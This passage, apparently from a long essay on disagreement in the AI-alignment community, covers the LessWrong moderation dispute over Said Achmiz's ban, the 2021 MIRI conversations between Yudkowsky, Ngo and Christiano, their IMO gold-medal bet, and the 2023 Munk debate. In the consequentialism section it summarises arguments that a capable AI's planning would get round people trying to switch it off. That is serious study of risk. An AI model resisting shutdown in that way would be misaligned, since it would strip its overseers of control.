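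The two sides also disagree about what happened in particular threads. In 2018 Benjamin Hoffman wrote a post that used yeast to illustrate a way of explaining things. The post criticised schools for teaching skills unconnected to students' lives, and for not teaching the kinds of skills people use in time-travel and Robinson Crusoe stories. Achmiz quoted the two passages together and added only "Hm." Habryka cites this comment as an example of Achmiz at his worst. Davis reads it as a relevant objection that fiction is a poor guide to real skills.

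A commenter called Jimmy, replying to Davis, suggests that Achmiz could have asked whether the argument fails because the stories are fictional, and what he was missing. That would have made the same objection without implying that Hoffman had said something too silly to discuss. The rough test for incivility suggested earlier, deleting the offending phrase, doesn't help with "Hm.", because Achmiz stated neither the objection nor any contempt.

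Habryka says that Achmiz then refused to do much intellectual work in the thread, which is hard to reconcile with the record. In a reply to the announcement, Achmiz counts more than a dozen further comments totalling almost 6,000 words, and Davis points out that Habryka had called one of them "a great comment".

Another of Davis's readers proposes a distinction that might help moderators, between petty objections that correct a real error and those that depend on refusing to understand what someone obviously meant. If a mathematician's proof has a sum that starts from 0 when it should start from 1, the error is harmless, but the author should want to know. If someone says they need to fill their car with gas, it isn't useful to object that they mean the tank. This reader thought the "Hm." comment was closer to the objection about the car. Davis replies that authors have an incentive to describe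 real errors as misunderstandings, so readers, not authors, should decide which kind of objection a comment makes.

Anna Salamon, who used to run the Center for Applied Rationality, offers an explanation that blames neither side's character. Most people rely on concepts that they find useful but can't define from first principles. LessWrong readers sometimes accept this and sometimes demand a justification for every part. Salamon suggests that Achmiz's questions sounded like a beginner's, so authors gave rough definitions meant to help a friendly reader, and he then tested those definitions as if they were finished. If he had said at the start that he was challenging the concept, they could have admitted that they couldn't yet justify it and carried on.

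This is only a guess, as Salamon says, but it fits alignment arguments well, since many of them depend on intuitions that their holders cannot fully spell out. A forum that never lets people use such intuitions loses ideas at an early stage, but weak ideas can become shared assumptions if the intuitions are never tested.

### What an unanswered question shows

Davis says Habryka misrepresents Achmiz's views on replying. Later the same day in 2020, Achmiz explained that the author need not reply personally, and that someone else could answer or link to an answer elsewhere. In 2023 he wrote that people should "by all means downvote and ignore" comments they thought were bad. He still thinks that simple requests for examples deserve an answer, and that readers may think less of an author who habitually fails to give one.

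Davis adds, correctly, that no rule can stop readers from drawing conclusions from silence. How much they should conclude depends on how often authors with and without good answers stay silent. Suppose readers think there is a 70% chance that an author has a good answer to a question. Suppose also that authors who have one stay silent half the time, and those who don't stay silent 90% of the time. Silence then lowers the chance that the author has a good answer to about 56%, since (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.56.

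On a forum where people feel free not to reply, the two rates of silence might be 85% and 95%. The same calculation then gives 68%, so readers learn almost nothing from silence. (All these figures are invented.) Moderators who want authors to be able to ignore questions can make silence less damaging by making it more common, without asking anyone to believe something false. This would work only if readers knew about the custom, and Habryka complains that most of them don't.

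### Whether authors left

A footnote in Habryka's announcement says that "many top authors" named Achmiz as a top reason for not wanting to post or comment. Sabien is the clearest case. After Achmiz wrote that there were no confirmed examples of such authors, Habryka found a 2023 comment in which Sabien told Achmiz that he had kept an essay off LessWrong because he could not exclude Achmiz from the discussion. Achmiz accepted this example.

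The evidence is weaker for the bloggers Scott Alexander and Jacob Falkovich, whom Habryka included in a list of discouraged authors in June 2025. Alexander told Davis that he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and could not remember any personal experience with him. Falkovich had written in 2018 that his impression of Achmiz changed from negative to positive once he learned that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose. Habryka replied that he had discussed Achmiz with both men, and Alexander later said that he trusted Habryka's memory of their conversation.

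Several other authors did complain publicly. Elizabeth van Nostrand, who has also been a moderator, thought it would be good if Achmiz left. A user called DirectedEvolution named him as one of three people who made the site worse for them, but opposed site-wide bans for causing discomfort. Arnold recalled seven private complaints from well-regarded users who were not moderators, though nobody outside the team can check these. One of those users said Achmiz was the reason they had left, and three or four said people like him made them take part less.

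Achmiz probably discouraged some good authors, but the evidence doesn't establish that there were many. Habryka says he would have banned Achmiz even if no prominent author had complained, because he had seen enough of the comments himself. Davis finds this odd, because if someone is driving authors away, we should expect authors to complain.

People can also leave because of a ban. Habryka asked anyone who quit in protest to say so publicly, and one regular critic announced that he was deactivating his account. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote in reply to Davis that the site had become less useful to her in the year after the ban. She values specific criticism and thought Achmiz was far above average at it, but she was unsure how much of the change was due to the ban. By contrast, another commenter likes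 a different community but rarely takes part in it because Achmiz is active there.

### Vaniver and Davis on courtesy

Vaniver, a board member of the organisation that runs LessWrong, sees the dispute as a clash between the site's older culture and its newer one. In the older culture, showing that something obstructed the flow of information was almost enough to settle an argument. Vaniver thinks the newer culture weighs such obstruction along with other drawbacks. As evidence, he says he usually understands the points Achmiz and Davis make, while they rarely understand criticism of themselves.

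Davis replies that being able to state both sides doesn't show which one is right. A professor of comparative religion might describe Islam better than most atheists can, but that wouldn't refute atheism. Vaniver agrees that understanding more views doesn't make someone right. He says the disagreement is about how to weigh harms such as authors' hurt feelings. Achmiz and Davis seem to him to give some of these harms no weight, but he considers them real and says a forum has to decide how much they matter.

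Vaniver's main example is the Royal Society, the English scientific academy founded in the 17th century. He says its members thought seriously about manners because they needed people to keep attending meetings and supplying data. Davis, who had assumed that the Society succeeded because of the experimental method, points to its motto, which tells members to take nobody's word for anything. Vaniver admits his argument relies mainly on one historian.

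Another participant, who has read some of the original sources, suggests how both could be right. In this account, the Society designed its rules of courtesy to make checking easier. Members were expected to verify everything for themselves, so they could ask for the details of an experiment without questioning anyone's honour. A member who tried an experiment and failed would report a different result rather than accuse the other of lying. If this is accurate, courtesy and rigour need not conflict, although the rules took deliberate work to set up and suited experiments better than philosophical arguments.

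Davis and Vaniver also disagree about whether people should learn to tolerate harsh criticism. Davis considers this a trainable skill and sees no reason to silence people who have it to keep others comfortable. Vaniver answers that the moderators objected to someone who required unusual resilience from everyone else, and that they banned nobody for being resilient. He also doubts that demanding this skill produces it, and thinks Davis leaves out the work of teaching it.

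Near the end of the reply, Davis sets aside the moderators' stated reasons and proposes a hidden one, that critics must protect the feelings and reputations of the in-group. Davis also declares "extreme disdain" for the whole moderation team. This is the least useful part of the reply, because an accusation about motives is hard to disprove and Davis's points about the evidence don't need it. When Salamon began a largely sympathetic response by affirming the moderators' authority, Davis called this a "loyalty pledge", and much of the exchange that followed was about Salamon's sincerity.

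### The site's tools

Most of LessWrong's tools are meant to limit the harm criticism does without removing critics. Readers can vote on a comment twice, once on its quality and once on whether they agree with it, so they can reward a good objection even if they think it is mistaken. But powerful users' votes count for more, so a score may reflect only a few opinions. When one of Achmiz's comments about the ban reached −18 for quality and −10 for agreement, another user cited the scores as some indication of what readers thought. Achmiz replied that the score came from two moderators whose votes were worth ten points each.

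Rate limits are meant to allow a critic's first objections but prevent long exchanges. Arnold thought Achmiz's first couple of comments on a post were usually worthwhile and the trouble came later. The ChangeMyView data described earlier give this some support, since long exchanges there rarely changed anyone's view. Lukas Gloor, who had called Achmiz's questions one of the most off-putting things about LessWrong, wrote in May 2024 that over the past year he had liked a couple of Achmiz's comments and remembered none that bothered him. The limit had lasted only three months, so it may not have caused the change.

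Authors can also moderate discussions of their own posts. In *New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*, Habryka (2018) announced that authors with enough karma (points earned from votes) could delete comments and bar people from their posts. They first had to choose one of three labels, from "Easy Going" to "Reign of Terror". The aim was to make good authors feel safe and to let different styles of discussion compete. The team acknowledged that one big consideration was that Yudkowsky would republish his writing on the site only if he could delete comments.

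Achmiz immediately objected that authors could remove criticism without leaving a trace, and proposed a public log of such actions. The team liked the idea and built one. Other users later argued that authors shouldn't judge their own critics, because that is when they are most likely to be biased. One moderator replied that a barred critic can still write a separate post, which more people may see than a comment. But someone who reads only the original post may never learn that the criticism exists.

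Davis argues that these author bans make a site-wide ban unnecessary, since eight users had already barred Achmiz from their posts. Habryka replies that Achmiz undermined the tool by publicly attacking authors who used it. Davis looked at those comments and found ordinary complaints about the feature and about being unable to reply. Davis also says that the moderators never properly publicised the tool, and one established user wrote in the discussion that he hadn't known it existed. Habryka says the moderators did encourage authors to use it. They could easily have tried showing every author a prominent reminder before imposing a three-year ban.

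Achmiz suggested other alternatives, including sections of the site with different standards of rigour, explicit rules against certain kinds of comment, and a way for users to hide comments from people they dislike. GreaterWrong, another website for reading LessWrong that Achmiz helped to build, already has this last feature. One moderator objected that hiding comments would be like a group conversation in which one person ignores another while everyone else keeps talking to both. An author who hid comments would also look unable to answer them, which is the problem Habryka most wanted to solve.

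The site also publishes dialogues, which are conversations that users write together and post as separate pieces, much like the alignment chat logs from 2021. The format was meant to give criticism the same prominence as the claim it addresses. After the ban, a member of the site's team wrote that the format hadn't worked especially well, mainly because dialogues were hard to read and arrange.

Neither Habryka's announcement nor Davis's reply measures how any of these tools affected the number of posts, errors caught or people who stayed. Both sides rely mostly on particular threads and on people's own accounts of their reasons.

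### Claims that could be tested

Researchers could check much of this because the comments are public and dated. If Achmiz discouraged authors, those he had often questioned should increase their posting after the ban relative to similar authors he had rarely questioned. The comparison is needed because posting across the site may rise or fall for other reasons. The test would miss people who were too intimidated to write a first post, so researchers would also need to survey readers who have never posted.

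If Davis's side is right that critics like Achmiz catch errors that others let pass, errors should go unchallenged for longer without them. Researchers could take posts of similar length and difficulty from before and after the ban, ask experts who don't know the dates to find factual or logical mistakes, and record how long it took for a commenter to point out each one. It would also help to count the corrections that authors accepted, since an author may ignore a correct objection because of its tone.

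Achmiz proposes the simpler exercise of collecting all his requests for examples and counting how often anyone readily supplied some. This would test Habryka's comparison with a seminar, which assumes that the questions were easy to answer. A high share would suggest that Achmiz was wasting authors' time. A low share would be weaker evidence in his favour, because authors may have had examples but been unwilling to spend an evening defending them. Habryka's suspicion about votes is easier to settle, because the site could publish how many people vote at each level of a thread without revealing who they are.

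Comparing LessWrong with another forum could help separate the effect of tone from that of petty objections. Arnold says one of the most common complaints about LessWrong is "too many nitpicky comments that feel like they're missing the point". Habryka mentions the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do the most good with their time and money, alongside LinkedIn as something he is glad LessWrong is not. If critics on the Effective Altruism Forum are gentler but nitpicking still drives writers away, then banning people who sneer would leave much of LessWrong's problem in place.

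Such tests could show how many posts a forum loses because of a harsh critic and how many mistakes the critic catches, but people would still have to judge how many lost posts one caught mistake is worth. Davis thinks a forum devoted to reasoning should aim at correctness even when this drives some authors away, while Vaniver thinks that if a forum loses its authors, its members will end up knowing less.

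## The 2021 conversations between Yudkowsky, Ngo and Christiano

In the autumn of 2021, several people who disagreed about alignment argued in private and then published the record. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, set up channels on the chat service Discord for him to talk with researchers who were more hopeful than he was. He spoke mainly with Richard Ngo, a safety researcher, and Paul Christiano, who published his list of agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky the following year. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, moderated the first conversation. Others joined later, including Ajeya Cotra and Carl Shulman, who both study the pace of AI progress, and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind.

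Rob Bensinger of MIRI edited the transcripts and posted them on LessWrong in stages in 2021 and 2022, as *2021 MIRI Conversations*. The editing fixed typos and a few confusing sentences but cut nothing of substance, and MIRI describes the transcripts as "deliberately highly unedited and raw". One reader gave the total as 198,846 words.

Nobody outside the group could interrupt, and participants could stop for the night and resume the next day. Ngo and Soares kept running summaries in shared documents, and Yudkowsky often asked them to change the wording. Participants could also add comments to things they had said weeks earlier, and others in the group could step in when two people were talking past each other. But with several people typing, questions sometimes arrived faster than Yudkowsky could answer them, and during one session he said he felt "sort of burned and harried".

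Yudkowsky had already debated takeoff publicly in 2008, when he and the economist Robin Hanson argued on a blog about whether it would be abrupt. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design could quickly become far more capable than everything else, a scenario that came to be called "foom". Hanson expected smoother progress from many specialised systems. In 2021 Yudkowsky said both had been wrong in the same direction, because companies had built powerful general systems by using far more computing power, without self-improvement. He blamed his own mistake partly on the audience. Because readers were agreeing with Hanson, he had concentrated on answering Hanson and neglected ways in which events might go further than either of them expected. The problem came from having an opponent to beat and readers to persuade, so better manners would not have prevented it.

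### Ngo and consequentialism

Yudkowsky and Ngo began their conversation on 5 September by discussing how difficult alignment is. Yudkowsky argued that humanity needs someone to use AI for a "pivotal act", an action that stops any later AI from destroying the world. He thought that an AI capable of this must search through possible courses of events and choose the ones that reach a goal. He calls this kind of search "consequentialism", which has little to do with the moral theory. He argued that it is dangerous by default because a search that is good at getting round obstacles will also get round people who try to switch the system off.

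Soares compared the problem to a laser that has to hit a small, distant target, refocusing in fog and changing direction when it meets mirrors. The designers want it to correct for every disturbance except the ones they cause, which is an odd requirement for a device built to stay on target.

Ngo agreed that a lot of consequentialism would be very dangerous but doubted that people needed so much of it. He suggested, for example, that an AI might only propose plans and leave people to carry them out. Yudkowsky answered that the danger lies in the plan, because one that is powerful enough to save the world and too complicated for people to check can kill them no matter who carries it out.

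By 14 September they were discussing how far to trust abstractions like consequentialism. Ngo compared it to recursive self-improvement, the process at the centre of the 2008 debate. Yudkowsky had made a powerful abstract argument about that process, but deep learning then produced impressive systems without it. Ngo said that anyone told in 2008 to expect such a surprise should have relied less on the argument, even without knowing what the surprise would be. He thought people should be similarly cautious about consequentialism.

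Yudkowsky replied that making a correct argument about the wrong subject is a different mistake from making a wrong argument about the right one. If a start-up fails because it can't hire programmers, its plan for serving a million users may still have been sound. Similarly, he thought his theory of self-improvement still described what a sufficiently smart AI would do. Ngo answered that the theory could guide forecasts only if nothing else made it less relevant, and that this unstated premise was false. Yudkowsky accepted that people should learn to state such premises, but said he had already allowed for surprises by telling people to prepare for a "miracle".

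Ngo had taken the word "miracle" to mean an event with negligible probability. Yudkowsky meant an unexpected development that people should be ready to exploit, though he put the chance of one saving humanity below 10%, largely because people were so unprepared. More than a week into their conversation, Ngo then said he was "significantly less confident about how much we actually disagree". Finding the misunderstanding was useful, but it didn't settle whether to trust the abstraction.

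Ngo tried to make that question testable by asking what the theory behind consequentialism had successfully predicted, for instance in economics. Yudkowsky said the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence. He also said Ngo would have to do exercises to grasp the underlying idea, such as repeatedly finding ways to extract money from someone whose choices are inconsistent, but that he didn't know how to prescribe them. Yudkowsky may have been right that some ideas can be learned only by using them, but that left Ngo with no good way to tell whether he lacked a skill or Yudkowsky was overconfident.

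Secrecy was another obstacle. On 25 September Ngo set out his views in a document, including why he thought humans achieve so much more than chimpanzees despite having similar brains. He credited culture and language more than any big change in how the brain works, and inferred that AI need not make a sudden leap either. Yudkowsky said he had a more detailed picture but would not describe the abilities that current systems lacked, because a correct list might help someone build a dangerous AI. Ngo asked how they could continue without spreading such information, and was still asking on 4 October.

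Yudkowsky did change his mind on a side issue. Ngo had compared the effort needed to ban AI internationally with the effort needed to ban chemical weapons. Yudkowsky called the comparison "politically crazy talk" and said a ban on AI would require threats of military action against former allies. Shulman also thought banning AI would be much harder, but pointed out that the most advanced chips all depended on a single supply chain, including one maker of lithography machines, ASML. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had "updated somewhat" and now thought that controlling the chips might take international cooperation on the scale of the First World War rather than the Second, although other countries might eventually copy the supply chain. Shulman had persuaded him with a specific fact about the chip industry, which Yudkowsky could assess without sharing anyone's intuitions about intelligence.

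In the final log, even agreeing on a description of the dispute took a lot of work. Shah had drafted a summary for a newsletter and sent it to Yudkowsky and Ngo. Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "main argument", because he had chosen those arguments to answer Ngo's questions. He also corrected a sentence about what would happen "unless we find a way to constrain the goals" of AI systems, saying it ruled out other solutions. Shah published a revised summary, which was the closest the series came to a joint text, though it carried only his name.

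Shah thought the debate should have spent more time on whether a fairly narrow AI could do alignment research, a question that also divides Hubinger and Leike. Yudkowsky said that people stayed optimistic about this by never describing the AI concretely. He said they could imagine a system that hands over the design for a safe superintelligence when someone asks whether it is useful, and one that helps with literature reviews when someone asks whether it is safe. Shah gave concrete examples, most of them about using AI to interpret the inner workings of other AI systems. Yudkowsky thought these might reveal that a system was planning to kill people without giving anyone a way to stop it. They agreed that it helped to separate the possibilities, but Shah observed that vagueness had turned out not to be the main reason they disagreed.

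In the public question-and-answer session that closed the series, Ngo said he didn't find Yudkowsky's core intuitions very implausible, but thought they were too weak to support such strong conclusions. He said different attitudes to high-level abstractions had limited the discussion, as they had in 2008, and that those attitudes were hard even to pin down. He thought more debate would probably run into the same differences. He recommended trying to "inhabit" Yudkowsky's worldview deeply enough to derive its conclusions independently, and then looking for new explanations that would expose clearer cruxes. Yudkowsky has continued to debate, including with the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving in 2026.

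### Christiano and the search for a prediction

The argument with Christiano started from his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", which gave a measurable definition of a gradual takeoff. Christiano predicted that the world economy would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, compared with the 3% or 4% that was usual at the time. If he was right, AI would visibly transform the economy well before becoming overwhelmingly powerful.

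Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay near its usual rate until AI killed everyone. He disputed the assumption that a system with 95% of the final technology would have a similar share of its effects. He argued that chimpanzees have most of the human brain's design but don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also thought regulation would keep much useful AI out of the economy, so even impressive systems might barely affect growth.

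Christiano replied that huge leaps become rarer as more people compete in a field and take the easy gains. In a neglected area, a team can make such a leap if it is large compared with earlier efforts. Christiano thought this explained DeepMind's success at the game of Go, where a large laboratory took over from individual programmers. He expected trillions of dollars to be going into AI before it could transform the world, so someone would probably have built a slightly worse version of any dangerous system first.

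Christiano pressed for bets partly out of irritation. Yudkowsky kept saying that events surprised people who thought like Christiano, which Christiano considered nonsense. Christiano said that anyone who wanted credit for being right had to say in advance what would happen, and he offered to bet on almost any question about AI. Yudkowsky then restated his complaint more gently, saying that when he tried Christiano's style of thinking himself, it did badly and he couldn't see how it ruled things out. Yudkowsky's disparaging remarks helped start a search for predictions, although a polite challenge might have done the same.

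Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a prediction to bet on because their views differed most about the last few years before a catastrophe. They considered betting on 10% growth in the world economy, but Christiano noted that Yudkowsky couldn't win until "doom". Yudkowsky named some developments that would support Christiano's view, such as companies spending $10 trillion to train a single model or fairly good programmers earning $20 million a year. He had more trouble naming an early event that would support his own.

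Yudkowsky and Christiano also each thought their own view fitted the present well. Cotra suggested betting on how many of a set of AI performance measures would rise faster than their trends. Yudkowsky predicted that this would fail because both men would look at the same data and claim the same trend. Christiano usually made narrower forecasts, so an odd event could count against him, while Yudkowsky often thought many outcomes were possible and gave none a high probability.

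Yudkowsky and Christiano made some progress by looking at past research. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever idea improved results more than quadrupling spending on computing would. He then checked the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and found gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in computing for English–German translation and tenfold for English–French. He accepted this as evidence against his view, although he expected such gains to shrink as the field grew. He added that if DeepMind beat its sister laboratory Google Brain tenfold on translation the next year, it would be "a significant strike" against him. Yudkowsky said he was increasingly optimistic that they were finding out what evidence would show Christiano was wrong.

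Their next test case was less successful. Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a new system that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play. If the reported result was true, he said, it was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" of modern AI. Christiano thought the improvement might be about fourfold in a year, on a measure that few researchers had worked on and that had little economic value. He said he would have given such a jump a probability of perhaps 10%, and that a few such events prove little without a count of all the times nothing dramatic happened. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he proposed an event, he was told that present conditions were too unlike the ones Christiano had in mind. Both had a point, and they couldn't settle the disagreement because neither had written down a probability beforehand.

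Cotra helped clarify their disagreement by discussing the Wright brothers' first flight. Yudkowsky compared the arrival of dangerous AI to the first flight, which people could not have predicted from the history of travel. In Christiano's view, as Cotra explained it, the first flight corresponded to early successes of deep learning, such as the image-recognition system AlexNet, so AI was already in a period like the decades after that flight, when engineers steadily made aircraft useful.

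Yudkowsky eventually asked whether Christiano's view depended on dangerous AI coming from a crowded, profitable line of research. Christiano said that something like this was "definitely a load-bearing assumption". This was a crux for Christiano but not a double crux on whether humanity would survive, because Yudkowsky had already written that he expected everyone to die even if AI developed in the crowded centre of the field. As with Mara and Tom when only Mara accepted the crux, evidence on this point could change Christiano's view without changing Yudkowsky's main conclusion.

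In 2021 the two men were searching for cruxes of this kind by themselves, in a chatroom, while also arguing about who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute later had groups of forecasters search for similar cruxes.

### Tone and the reaction of readers

Much of the language was blunt, and some of it was uncivil. Yudkowsky questioned Christiano's honesty by calling one of his phrases "disingenuous", which added nothing to the objection that followed. He also wrote that the sort of person taken in by Christiano's essay was the sort taken in by Hanson in 2008. Christiano told Yudkowsky that his models were "bonkers", and wondered whether Yudkowsky was failing to understand, not trying, or saying annoying things for effect.

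Yudkowsky was aware of his tone, and at the end of his comments on the essay he wrote that he was tired, had lost a lot of hope and no longer had the energy for calm arguments. He and Christiano still kept talking and asking what the other meant, and their friendliest exchanges came when they were working out what would surprise Christiano. They had known each other for years and shared a concern about AI risk, so strangers might not have recovered as easily.

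Commenters could be harsh too. Under *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a related conversation published shortly before the series, one commenter attacked MIRI in what they called a rant. They said there was a taboo on criticising MIRI and Yudkowsky too hard, and that they could break it only when annoyed enough. They later apologised for being "needlessly aggressive, status-focused and uncharitable", but said the underlying issues still mattered to them and that others had explained them better. If such a taboo existed, it may have made criticism of MIRI ruder by keeping calmer critics quiet.

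One reader of the takeoff exchange ran a poll asking people to rate their views before and after reading it, on a scale from 1 (full agreement with Christiano) to 9 (full agreement with Yudkowsky). The 35 responses showed a shift towards Yudkowsky's view.

| | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.2 | 6.06 |
| Median | 5 | 7 |

The poll result surprised some readers. One, who thought Yudkowsky seemed "angry and uncharitable", had expected people who already sided with Christiano to come away more confident. The result is consistent with Vargiu et al.'s finding that incivility does not reliably make arguments less persuasive. But the only respondents were people who had read a long log to the end and chosen to answer, and nobody tested a calmer version of the conversation.

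The shift may also reflect how much each man argued. One commenter said that Yudkowsky made many arguments in that log, while Christiano made few because he was mostly trying to find a bet. Another said that people predictably move towards a book's thesis after reading it, because they don't allow for the arguments they haven't heard. If so, Christiano may have lost some support among readers by looking for a testable disagreement. One respondent's view hadn't changed at all because they found the post too confusing to say how the two views differed.

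One commenter thought Yudkowsky was avoiding bets and making his theory unfalsifiable, but soon worried about having put this too strongly and offered to withdraw the remark. Another replied that it was useful to hear people's own impressions, and that tone-policing starts when people worry aloud about the impressions others might have. This distinction is sensible because readers who say an argument put them off are giving evidence of its effect rather than guessing how others reacted.

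In the closing discussion, Christiano attributed the trouble between him and Yudkowsky more to how they communicated than to how they thought, citing different skills, tastes and standards for discussion. Ngo attributed it to different attitudes to abstraction. Both explanations may be right, since people who trust different kinds of argument will probably also explain themselves differently.

### The Olympiad bet

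The conversations led to one clear public bet, on whether AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school pupils attempt six hard problems. In a discussion of the logs, a reader mentioned that the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance at about 8%. Yudkowsky said it was at least 16%. Christiano first said 4%, then raised his estimate to 8% after going through ten past contests and finding that four correct answers were sometimes enough for gold. He kept 4% as his estimate that AI would solve the most difficult problem.

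In February 2022, Christiano set out the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky on the International Mathematical Olympiad in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky would win if, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest could earn gold under its time limits. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's probability of this as exactly 16%.

An AI gold medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's (0.16 / 0.08 = 2), so if the bet ended that way, someone comparing the two views should double the odds in Yudkowsky's favour. A doubling of the odds is called one bit of evidence. If no AI won gold, the odds should shift towards Christiano by a factor of only 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.1, or about an eighth of a bit. The table applies these factors to observers who start with different opinions and treat the two views as the only possibilities.

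| Confidence in Yudkowsky's view before the bet | After a gold | After no gold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 19% |
| 50% | 67% | 48% |
| 80% | 89% | 79% |

A win for Yudkowsky only doubles the odds in favour of his view, so someone who started at 100 to 1 against him would need seven such wins, on unrelated questions, before thinking his view the more likely one (2⁷ = 128). A bet in which one side gave a probability of one third and the other two thirds would have been more useful, because either result would have shifted the odds by a factor of two. Yudkowsky thought it would be very hard to find a question on which they differed by that much.

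Christiano also wrote that if he lost the bet, he would raise his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. But he warned that the bet mostly tested a hunch about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so the result would be weak evidence about progress in crowded fields, and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. One reader thought that doubling the odds was far too much when neither man had spent long on the question, and suggested a shift of about 5%. Christiano largely agreed that observers need not follow the formula, because the bet tested a few hours of each man's thinking more than it tested their underlying theories.

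Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained how he would judge the result in a comment on a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to exist by 15 July and finish each day's problems in four and a half hours, and only complete solutions would count. He had also noticed an ambiguity, because Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", which would have allowed several more months. Christiano would have put the probability at about 10% if AI could attempt the 2025 problems until December. If an AI first succeeded in the autumn, he wrote, he and Yudkowsky would have predicted different events.

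This turned out not to matter. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), published on 19 July, quoted OpenAI's announcement that an experimental language model had reached gold level under contest conditions, without tools or internet access. Google also announced a gold. The prediction market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives a reason to treat the medals as weak evidence. Both companies' models solved the same five problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Christiano's separate forecast about the hardest problem therefore held that year, but it can't be used to score him against Yudkowsky, who had never given a probability for it.

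Christiano thought that in his first estimates he had made the common mistake of overrating the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew well, having competed in the Olympiad himself. Public progress in AI mathematics had also been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had imagined a more traditional theorem prover winning gold in an easy year, and had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve the hardest combinatorics problems. By the end of the bet, one commenter had lost track of which views it was supposed to distinguish.

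The same search for predictions turned to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Yudkowsky said he was "pretty fine" with AI proving it before the world ended. He put the chance at perhaps 40% if only about five years remained and 65% if there was longer, and thought designing molecular machines was a far more dangerous ability. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in November 2026 that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a proof-checking language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Because Yudkowsky had allowed for such a proof, it does not count against his view, although people might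 take it as a sign that AI can do extraordinary mathematics without the disaster he predicts.

Christiano had given a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would arrive before the world economy grew by 7% a year for a sustained period. Yudkowsky thought this more likely, but he hesitated to commit even to 80%, because growth might reach 7% for reasons unrelated to AI. If he had committed to 80%, the proof would have shifted the odds towards him by a factor of 2.4, slightly more than the Olympiad did. But they never agreed on terms. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, so people could dispute whether the proof was automated.

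## Live debates before an audience

The 2021 conversations had no audience until MIRI published them. In a live debate, speakers have about an hour, can't stop to check a paper, and may face a vote at the end. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) challenged Pinker, a psychologist, to an in-person debate, then agreed with him that such debates are bad for seeking truth.

### The Munk Debate

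On 22 June 2023, the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, filled Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto for a debate on the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued for the motion. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. Each speaker had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, then closing statements.

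Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. 92% said they might change their minds, which the moderator called a possible record for the series. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked for the second vote by email. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, initially reported a result of 61% to 39%, and a commenter later gave the organisers' updated tally of 64% to 36%.

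The winner of a Munk debate is the side that gains support, regardless of which side has the majority. LeCun and Mitchell therefore won, although nearly two thirds of the votes were still against them. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a 3% swing, while Global Nerdy, a technology blog, reports 4%. The difference is probably due to rounding.

A swing this small could have occurred without anyone changing their mind. If 40% of the motion's opponents had answered the email but only 35% of its supporters had, the second vote would have come out at 64% to 36% even if everyone voted as before. These response rates are invented, but nobody published the real ones. Von Wendt noticed that the people seated behind the stage split almost evenly when the moderator asked for a show of hands, so the shift in the hall may have been larger than the email vote showed.

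A vote can swing only slightly even when many people change their minds, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. Munk Debates (2023) repeated a report that only 3% of the audience had changed their minds, but 3% is the net change. If the same people voted both times, between 3% and 69% of them switched. The figure would be 3% if everyone who switched moved in the same direction, and 69% if 36% left the motion's side and 33% joined it. The true figure is probably near the low end, but the organisers would have to match each person's two votes to find out.

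A yes-or-no vote also misses most of the ways a belief can change. The economist Joshua Gans attended the debate and firmly opposed the motion both before and after it, so his vote would have shown no change. But in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*, he writes that LeCun made him "very nervous" about trusting scientists to sort out the problems, at least in the short term.

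Gans's own reasons for opposing the motion never came up on stage, so even good arguments on other points were unlikely to change his mind. He thinks a superintelligent machine would have little reason to start a damaging fight over one planet, and that it would hesitate to upgrade itself because it might lose control of its successor. He also thinks that if such machines tended to take over, we might expect to see some that aliens had built.

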